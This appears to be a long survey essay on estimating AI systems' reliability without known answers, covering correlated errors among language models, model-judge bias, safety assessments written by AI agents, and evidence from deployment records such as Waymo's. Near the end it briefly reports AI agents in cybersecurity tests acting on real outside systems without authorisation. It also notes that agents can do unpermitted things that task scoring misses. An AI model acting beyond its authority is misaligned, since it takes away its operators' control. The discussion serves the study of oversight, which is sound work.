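Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed a more general problem in medicine, where several observers record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate the observers' error rates. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

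Later researchers reduced the method's requirements or added other evidence. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) borrows from the assessment of medical tests and needs only two classifiers because it uses two sets of cases. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger's *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives a fast method for larger groups of classifiers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, combines agreement with checks on whether the answers break logical rules. Its estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracy on four data sets.

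Work on language models has kept the assumption of independence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to panels of language models that judge other models' answers, and assumes that the judges err independently given the true answer. It also measures the disagreement within each panel, which is zero for any unanimous panel, whether its verdict is right or wrong.

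A fourth classifier provides a partial test of whether the errors are independent. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), the estimates from different trios matched when the errors had little correlation and diverged when they had a lot. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, uses similar inconsistencies to reject trios that are too correlated, but acknowledges that his method has blind spots. For example, four copies of one network can pass such a test even though they make identical errors, because they always agree, so every trio gives the same estimate of 100% accuracy.

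*CARE* (2026) tries to model the correlation between judges by estimating hidden factors, such as an answer's length or style, that may sway several of them at once. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a small set of cases with known answers and finds that correcting the whole panel's scores usually works better than keeping only its most accurate judges. Even a small checked sample would help the company. A clerk who checked 200 invoices on which two networks agreed would find two or three errors if the networks' errors were independent and about 12 if they correlated at 0.5.

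### Programs written separately

The idea of voting among the outputs of separately written programs came from hardware, where a spare part helps because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this independence does not automatically carry over to design mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially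 more often than independence would predict. In a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level, though only "for the particular problem" in the experiment. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

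Keeping programming teams apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but their errors can still be correlated because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, if 10% of inputs are difficult, and two programs each fail on 55% of those and 5% of the rest, each program fails on 10% of inputs overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both programs fail on 3.25% of all inputs, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall failure rates.

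Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share its misunderstandings as well as having trouble with the same difficult inputs.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, they chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing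 for company and design.

Independent models would share more wrong answers than random picking predicts, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured the similarity of two models by how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure, and the most different scored 0.086. A company that picks dissimilar models can therefore expect fewer shared failures, but still more than would occur by chance.

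Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version. All nine judges in the study favoured models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

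Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

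Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. For a given question, the random errors of repeated runs were nearly independent, but different models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Averaging more models therefore leaves much of the shared error in place.

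### Why pairs are not enough

The correlation between each pair of models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. If three yes-or-no networks are each wrong on 10% of invoices, and every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, all three could be wrong together on as few as 1% of invoices or as many as 5.5%. A company couldn't distinguish these two cases by agreement rates, because in both, each pair agrees on 91% of invoices and all three agree on 86.5%. But unanimous answers would be wrong 1.2% of the time in the first case and 6.4% in the second. A majority vote would be wrong on 14.5% of invoices in the first case, which is worse than using one network, and on 5.5% in the second.

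In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. No vote or other way of choosing among their answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2% of problems. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

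The format of a question mattered too. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model failed. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, every model failed the same ten. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck, which makes the models' knowledge look more diverse than it is.

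Combining models can still help if they are about equally good. Votes among three models drawn from a mixed pool of 15 were less accurate on average than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. But when Chen chose six models of similar accuracy, groups of three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. A different model is a better check than another run of the same one, though the models' errors in this test were still far from independent.

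### Unanimous and wrong

Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether agents built on them would succeed at the programming tasks described earlier, before the models attempted them. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If every pair of models agreed equally often, the formula for three networks would give an estimate of about 95% for their accuracy.

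The formula fails here because the models erred in the same direction. They nearly always predicted that they would succeed, and one model's average estimate was 99%, but they usually failed. Three people who say "yes" to every question will also agree perfectly. The models were predicting the results of three separate attempts rather than judging the same piece of work, but agreement among a panel of judges with the same bias would be just as misleading.

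When the systems were told to look for bugs, three-way agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and the share of those agreements that were correct rose to 38%. Out of 100 tasks, wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27 and correct ones rose from about 11 to 17, so most agreements were still wrong. The systems told to look for bugs had also seen the finished code, so the instructions may not explain the whole change.

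### Witnesses and second opinions

Courts and doctors rely on agreement between people, and here too it matters how each person came to an opinion. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 30%. If a second independently names the same person, it rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. But if the second and third are repeating what the first told them, it stays at 30%. If the witnesses are guessing at random, each is right 10% of the time, and the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

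The philosopher Erik Olsson has stressed both requirements: the witnesses must be independent, and each must have some credibility alone. He and, separately, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied what philosophers call coherent reports, which fit together without being identical. They proved in the early 2000s that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the reported claims can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, other things being equal. This is true even when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility.

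An invented case shows the difficulty. Three witnesses each report one part of a story, and an investigator compares two such stories.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts true, before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one part false | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly two parts false | 0% | 70% |
| All three parts false | 70% | 10% |
| All true, after reports from good witnesses | 83% | 85% |
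| All true, after reports from weak witnesses | 35% | 30% |

In this example, a good witness is ten times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false, and a weak witness is twice as likely. Story B is more credible than story A if the witnesses are good, but less credible if they are weak. Any ranking based on coherence alone must therefore be wrong for one group of witnesses. The investigator first has to know something about how reliable the witnesses are. In the same way, a company has to know something about how reliable its networks are before it can rely on how well their answers fit together.

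People's errors are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors and reports 0.77 between those of three older language models on 568 questions. If all errors are equally large, averaging any number of forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is worth at most five independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.77, it is worth at most 1.3. But Spiro's measure exaggerates the dependence between the models' errors, because he defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcome on each question. Forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no information. The human figure also comes from other research, so the gap between people and models may be smaller on the same questions.

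An investigator can ask human witnesses whether they have spoken to each other or read the same newspaper, and can keep them apart before they testify. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for AI agents, which should form their judgements separately before anyone combines them. Separating the agents does not undo shared training, however, and outsiders often can't find out what two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no public statement linking the models.

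### Ten papers with one assumption

The problem becomes more serious when AI systems produce the evidence about other AI systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to judge whether their successors are safe. It argues that the resulting safety assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

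Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can safely test a powerful system by letting it cause serious harm. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, so training agents to win human approval will favour errors that reviewers miss. An assessor must then combine many results into one risk estimate. If the results share an assumption and the assessor treats them as independent, the estimate will be too optimistic, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

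Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a new system is safe, and each paper doubles those odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the risk that the system is unsafe to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make all ten papers worthless, and their results don't change that chance, the risk is about 5%, some 50 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

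Human researchers also share assumptions. Physicists, for example, long accepted an ether that carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents because copies of one model share their training, produce research in large volumes and may make mistakes that people do not think to look for. The studies of correlated errors support the concern about shared training, but they mostly use questions with known answers. Nobody has yet shown that AI-written research has more correlated errors than human research on the same problem. The argument shows that an assessment can mislead without deceit, but not how likely this is.

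This argument would be much weaker if a single decisive experiment could settle whether a system was safe, since there would be little evidence to combine. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest explicitly mapping which results depend on which assumptions. Such a map can correct for the theory that the ten papers openly share, but not for an assumption that nobody has noticed. Results can also depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated, as can happen with three networks.

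One proposal is to test agents on sets of related events with known outcomes, to see whether they combine correlated evidence correctly. Another is to have them continue research projects whose results came out after the agents' training ended. Both tests would compare the agents' conclusions with answers that did not come from the agents. Neither would provide such answers about whether a new system is safe, and a wrong assessment could lead developers to release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

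## Is a long record of success enough?

After its release, a system's record grows with every day of use. A company whose network has decided on three million invoices with few complaints may feel it needs no other evidence, whatever goes on inside the network. Some philosophers of science have defended a more careful version of this view.

### Reliable without being transparent

Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation the way a mathematician can check a proof. If scientists had to, they could never justify believing a simulation's result. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes computational reliabilism, which adapts process reliabilism to computers. On this view, a scientist may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if she can't follow its steps.

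Durán (2025) extends the idea to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He treats reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs rather than a record of having produced them. A network that has made 3,000 correct decisions may have been lucky, so its record is evidence of the propensity but not proof of it.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable. The first combines verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which compares models that differ in structure. In one of their examples, researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy twice, once by tracking individuals and once by tracking whole local populations. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would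 affect, so the predicted timing deserves more trust than the predicted size. The third source is a technique's history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

Durán now sorts such indicators into technical performance, scientific practice (the theories and expertise that go into a system) and scrutiny by a wider community. He says technical performance is not enough. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify photographs of faces as criminal or non-criminal. It reached an AUROC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal,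 because the network had no connection to any theory or evidence about crime.

An assessor could also doubt this network without having a theory of crime. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, the network might have learned to recognise the source, much as the invoice network learned to recognise rejection stamps.

### Which indicators apply to a network?

Durán and Formanek designed their list of indicators for simulations, in which scientists choose the equations. Several of the indicators are much weaker evidence of reliability for systems produced by training.

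| Indicator | For a simulation | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Shows that the program solves its equations | Covers the code that runs the network, but no equation defines a correct decision |
| Validation | Compares results with measurements | Still works, within the limits of any test record |
| Robustness analysis | Compares models with different structures | Weaker, because different networks often make the same mistakes |
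| History of the technique | Shows which methods have worked | Supports the training method more than the particular network |
| Built-in theory and expertise | Scientists put known laws into the model | Mostly missing, though experts can judge the outputs |
| Outside scrutiny | Other scientists question and repeat the work | Still works where someone can check the outputs |

A technique's history is less helpful than it seems, because a method with an excellent record can still produce a network with a fault that earlier ones did not have. D'Amour and colleagues showed this through the differences between their retrained copies.

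Durán accepts that a system without built-in theory needs more outside support. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, used a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a second system that suggests the same drug from data analysis alone. He would accept its suggestion only after clinical trials and other research had supported it. Most neural networks resemble the second system, so the remaining indicators of their reliability mainly involve checking their outputs.

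Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, draw a similar conclusion from astronomy. Astronomers combine radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, but they collect data faster than they can analyse them. Their 2024 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2018. Neural networks might clear the backlog. Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and in those cases they see little need to explain how the networks work. But checking every image by the older methods would bring the backlog back. If astronomers check only some images, they are relying on the networks' test record for the rest.

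None of this gives a company a failure rate. Durán and Formanek say they cannot measure how much reliability each source confers, and Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. A company can still use the indicators to support a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, but it would need the records of comparable networks to quantify that belief.

### One disastrous error

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had tried to store a measure of horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Engineers had reused this part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

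The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that egregious errors undermine any account of reliability based on how often a system succeeds. One such error hardly changes the success rate, but it can destroy our grounds for relying on the system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) offers a different reply to this objection for each of several kinds of error.

On one view, a random error is bad luck and doesn't change a favourable assessment of the system. The test for randomness is to run the system again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test is weak for a language model. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of making an error on a particular input, a second run has a 90% chance of not repeating it. Calling the error bad luck also doesn't reduce how often it harms people.

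If conditions have changed, Durán would suspend the assessment rather than withdraw it. For example, a face recognition system may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users can stop relying on it for masked faces and resume once the masks are gone or the developers have adapted the system. This is sensible, but users have to know that masks matter. The Ariane engineers did not realise that the new flight path mattered to the old software.

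Sometimes the assessor has used the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did when they relied on accuracy alone. Durán would then require her to adopt a better one if one is available. In other cases an indicator is missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán recommends giving doctors and other communities more responsibility for catching such errors, which he describes as a partial return to a human-centred approach.

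These replies mostly help people decide what to do after a serious error, but give them little warning of the next one. Durán acknowledges that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can give.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the assessor states a separate failure rate for each level of severity. Suppose a company claims that its network decides at most one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, and wrongly pays out more than $100,000 on at most one in a million. One such payment in the first 3,000 invoices is consistent with the first claim but casts serious doubt on the second, because an error that rare would occur so early only about 0.3% of the time. Humphreys is right that one error can be decisive, and it is decisive here because the company claimed such a low rate. To support the second claim,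 the company needs about three million invoices without such a payment.

Another objection is that a long record may not show whether to follow a system or a person when they disagree. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medical AI, which suggests following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) replies that the answer can depend on how broad a group of patients they are compared on. A system might be right about 93% of all patients and a doctor about 90%, while the doctor does better with patients over 80. This is the generality problem again, and a longer record does not solve it, although it can provide enough cases to compare the two on narrower groups.

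In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether indicators such as good engineering practice justify trust in a system's outputs. He also challenges the idea that anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features.

### Judging a network like a medicine

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and the philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that we should treat medical AI the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* explains his comparison. Researchers often know that patients who take a drug tend to recover but lack a theory of why. Medicine can still establish that the drug works, mainly through randomised controlled trials.

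In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. If there are enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in age, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. A large difference in results is then very likely to come from the drug. The researchers don't need to know how the drug works in the body, because they are comparing what happens to the patients.

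The same design works for a network. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women having mammograms to two groups. Two human readers examined each image in one group, and readers supported by an AI system examined the images in the other. Early results showed similar cancer detection rates and much less work for staff in the AI group. This is better evidence than a score on archived images because it includes how doctors responded to the system. But it applies to the combination of doctors and system, and similar detection rates don't show that the two groups' readers missed the same kinds of cancer.

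A trial can still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 under the 3/p rule, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million later patients. Doctors therefore continue to report suspected side effects after a drug's approval, and regulators look for patterns. Because many cases go unreported, these reports are better for discovering a danger than for measuring it. Prescription records help by showing roughly how many people have taken the drug.

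This later evidence accumulates because the drug stays the same. Reports made ten years apart concern the same molecule, and human bodies change little in that time. But if a developer updates a hospital's network every six months, the result of a two-year trial is an average over four versions. That average may describe none of them well, and the hospital will probably be using a fifth version by the time the result appears.

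Uses change as well. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and doctors who prescribe it for others know that they are going beyond the evidence. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of approved uses. Staff at a hospital that buys one to summarise notes may soon ask it about doses. People can also adapt to a network, as when suppliers learn which invoices it approves. Arthritis doesn't adapt to a drug in this way, but bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors know that an antibiotic's past success may not last.

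Ratti and Zuchowski raise a more basic difficulty with the analogy. Trials work for drugs despite our ignorance of mechanism, so the fact that networks are equally opaque does not show that trials will work equally well for them. They therefore read the comparison as a source of research strategies rather than as a prediction that trials will succeed. On this reading, London's argument gives developers a good reason to run trials, but someone still has to show how far the results apply to later versions and other uses.

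### Counting miles

Self-driving cars probably have the most complete record of real-world use of any opaque learned system. They do one kind of job, their operators log every mile, crashes usually leave evidence, and their performance can be compared with that of human drivers.

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

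One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing RAND's 275 million miles without a death. That figure is therefore a minimum, and most fleets that deserved to pass would need more miles.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so we can learn more about them from a shorter record. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, one serious-injury crash per five million and one fatal crash per 100 million. Over 50 million miles, they would average 200 injury crashes, 10 serious-injury crashes and 0.5 fatal crashes. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance and has 100 injury crashes, five serious-injury crashes and no fatal crashes.

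| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Fleet's record | Chance of doing so well at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 200 | 100 | Practically zero |
| Serious injury | 10 | 5 | 7% |
| Fatal | 0.5 | 0 | 61% |

The fleet has clearly reduced injury crashes and has probably reduced serious ones. Its record without a death is almost no evidence that it has reduced fatal ones, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had no deaths more often than not. The fleet would need to drive a billion miles to have as much evidence about fatal crashes as it has about serious ones, with five crashes where human drivers would have had ten.

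Waymo's published record follows this pattern. In 2025 its researchers reported on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with no one behind the wheel through January of that year. They compared the crashes in Waymo's mandatory reports to the federal government with crash rates for human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or led to suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent.

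That is strong evidence about injuries, but not about deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over this distance, with a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo's cars have driven much further since, but in a record of this kind the rate of the least serious crashes always becomes clear first.

The comparison also depends on the data used for human drivers. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own, so a comparison based on police records alone would make human drivers look too safe. Researchers can correct for the missing reports, but if they overestimate how many are missing, Waymo's cars will look too safe by comparison. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

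The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because it includes people who are drunk or asleep. If such drivers account for 3% of miles and 30% of deaths, the death rate among everyone else is 28% below the average. Showing that a fleet is no deadlier than those other drivers would then take about 380 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. The average driver is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the cars would make the roads safer overall, but a careful driver choosing between her own car and a driverless taxi needs the stricter one.

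Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and the company supplied the mileage, so an independent analysis would be more convincing. The public crash reports make part of such an analysis possible. The result also covers only the places and weather in which the cars drove. Heavy snow would be a new condition, so the miles from warmer cities would be much weaker evidence of safety in a snowy city.

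Waymo's total also includes miles driven by earlier versions of its software. Anyone who uses all those miles to judge the current version is assuming that the updates did not make it worse. This is fairly plausible if crash rates have stayed level or fallen through many updates, but a new version could still have a rare fault that would not show up in its first few million miles.

### Agents that change every few months

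General-purpose agents change faster than cars and do far more kinds of work. In 2026 alone, researchers published tests of both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. If the company that processes 10,000 invoices a year replaces its network every four months, each version handles about 3,300 invoices. Even if a clerk checks them all and finds no errors, the record supports a failure rate of at most about one in 1,100. The company has that much evidence only on the day it retires the version.

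Prompts, policies, tools and workflows can change as well as the model, and Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a change affects. Some newer systems also turn their own experience into lasting changes. Pan and colleagues would treat each of these as a repair that creates a new version and requires new evidence. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls a related difficulty "update opacity".

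A company does not always have to start again from nothing. It can run the old and new versions on the same invoices and count how often their decisions differ. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if they differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

The company doesn't need to know the correct answers to make this comparison, so it can use hundreds of thousands of invoices without having a clerk check them. If the versions agree on all of 300,000 randomly chosen invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the update has raised the failure rate by at most one in 100,000. If they disagree on 0.5% of invoices, a clerk can check only those to find out which version is better. The bound holds only for the mix of invoices in the comparison. The comparison is most useful after small updates, and much less useful for an agent that carries out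 long tasks, because two versions will rarely take all the same steps and someone has to judge whether each difference matters.

The biggest gap in the agents' record is often how much they have been used. Pan and colleagues note that developers and users of AI systems rarely record this, and propose public registries listing how many systems are in use and how many task-hours or tool calls they have completed. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether ten reported incidents came from a thousand tasks or a billion.

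Reports of single incidents are still useful because they show what can go wrong. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Anyone who deploys a similar system now knows to check for such errors. But these cases don't show how common the errors are, and they include only failures that someone noticed and made public.

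In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others reported that AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had acted on real outside systems without authorisation. Pan and colleagues attribute such incidents to a combination of causes, including the agents' conduct and weak oversight of the tests. The incidents cannot be used to estimate how often agents would do this in normal use, because the testers had reduced or switched off ordinary safeguards.

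Earlier records of success may not show whether agents stayed within their authority, because the testers designed the evaluations to measure what agents could do. An agent can complete every task in such a test and still do something its operators never permitted. If the score counts only completed tasks, the record will omit the unauthorised action, and running more tests with the same scoring will not reveal it.

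## What would a theory of failure modes add?

Most cases in a long record are ones the system was never likely to get wrong. With a theory of failure modes, a tester can tell which cases are worth her time. Flight examiners, for example, test pilots on engine failures in a simulator, because they might observe ordinary flights for a whole career before seeing an engine fail.

### A thousandth of the tests

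Suppose a theory shows that the invoice network fails only on invoices with a handwritten correction, which make up one invoice in 1,000. Write c for the share of invoices with a correction, r for the failure rate on those, and u for the failure rate on all the others. The failure rate in use is

c × r + (1 − c) × u

If the theory is right, u is 0. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 clean tests on corrected invoices support a value of r below one in 1,000, and so a failure rate in use below one in a million. Random testing would need about three million clean tests for the same claim. At a minute per test, checking takes 50 hours instead of 50,000.

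Three million random invoices would include about 3,000 with a correction. Someone who tests at random therefore eventually gathers the same evidence, but she spends 99.9% of her time on invoices on which the theory already predicts no failure.

The company could also skip the tests and give every corrected invoice to a clerk. She would get about ten of the 10,000 invoices a year, and the network would make no errors on the rest. For a small company, this is probably the greater benefit of the theory.

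### What the company has to know

The calculation depends heavily on the theory that the network fails only on corrected invoices. If it also errs on one in 10,000 ordinary invoices, the true failure rate is about 100 times the claimed one, and the 3,000 tests can't reveal this because they all use corrected invoices. If an assessor is 90% sure of the theory, no number of such tests can raise her guaranteed confidence in the claimed rate above 90%.

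A weaker theory would still help. If a share s of all failures involves a correction, the failure rate in use is

c × r / s

so even at a share of one half, the 3,000 tests support a rate below two in a million. But counting failures is a slow way to establish the share. If 100 known failures all involve corrections, the company can be 95% confident that at most 3% of failures have another cause. A network that fails once in a million invoices has to process about 100 million of them to fail 100 times. The evidence for the theory therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's mechanism or the failures of similar systems. Bridge engineers had both the physics of cracks and hundreds of test beams.

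The company also has to know how common corrections are. A clerk can easily count them without knowing whether the network decided correctly. If corrections become ten times as common, the same tests support a weaker claim, a failure rate of one in 100,000.

Finally, the 3,000 test invoices have to resemble the corrected invoices that the network will process. A company that receives ten such invoices a year would need 300 years to collect them. It could instead search a much larger archive, or have staff write corrections on old invoices, but then it would have to assume that staff make corrections as suppliers do in every respect that affects the network.

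### A story for why it works

Some researchers want a theory for a more basic reason than reducing the number of tests. By 2017 several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, thought that developers who do not understand intelligence cannot explain why their system behaves well. They were suspicious of any expectation of good behaviour that lacked such an explanation.

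One of their examples of understanding was minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. The program assumes that its opponent will always make the best reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person could reason the same way, so anyone can follow why the program plays a given move. They can also predict failures. If the program looks six moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, it will misjudge some positions where the decisive move is the seventh.

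The MIRI researchers also discussed tasks without quick feedback. Scientists predict what happens in distant galaxies by applying simple rules of reasoning that they tested nearby. If a network's reasoning doesn't follow such rules, or nobody knows what they are, its success on tasks that people can check gives little reason to trust it on tasks they can't.

Paul Christiano had the opposite intuition, that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles, such as evolution, and a great deal of detail that no simple rule captures. Researchers have often built systems from an idealised account of how people solve a problem, and these have not always been the most capable. The success of deep learning suggests that the best way to get good rules of reasoning is usually to let a system learn them. If that is right, there may be no short theory of why a capable network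 works.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests, because Christiano also wanted principled work on tasks without quick feedback. Their disagreement matters a good deal for advice on a 30-year investment, because the system's makers cannot wait for the outcomes, and less for invoices, where a clerk can find the right answer in a few minutes.

### Can anyone assess what nobody can interpret?

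In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato argues from the philosophy of science that test results are never enough to judge reliability. He separates statistical uncertainty, whose distribution we know, from systematic uncertainty, which covers everything else, including the effects of a wrong model or unbalanced data. An assessor can estimate systematic uncertainty only by adding assumptions. More data will not supply those assumptions, for the same reason that more archived invoices could not show that the network relied on the clerks' stamps.

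Established sciences also rest on assumptions that can turn out to be wrong. Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before physicists found that they do not always hold. But Scorzato thinks scientists have three advantages over people who build networks. A textbook theory covers many phenomena with few enough assumptions that people can review them all. Its parameters have to agree with evidence from other fields. And scientists can usually state in measurable terms where the theory applies, so they can withhold predictions outside that range.

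Nobody knows which details of a deep network's training affect the result, so Scorzato counts all its training data and the starting values of all its parameters among its assumptions. Since no person can review these, he doubts that an assessor can even say precisely what she is assessing. He concludes, contrary to computational reliabilism, that a plausible judgement of reliability requires interpretability.

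This conclusion seems too strong for the invoice network. A clerk can bound last month's error rate by checking a random sample of that month's decisions, whatever the network's assumptions are. Taken literally, Scorzato's condition would also mean that an auditor could not judge a bookkeeper, since nobody can list the bookkeeper's assumptions either.

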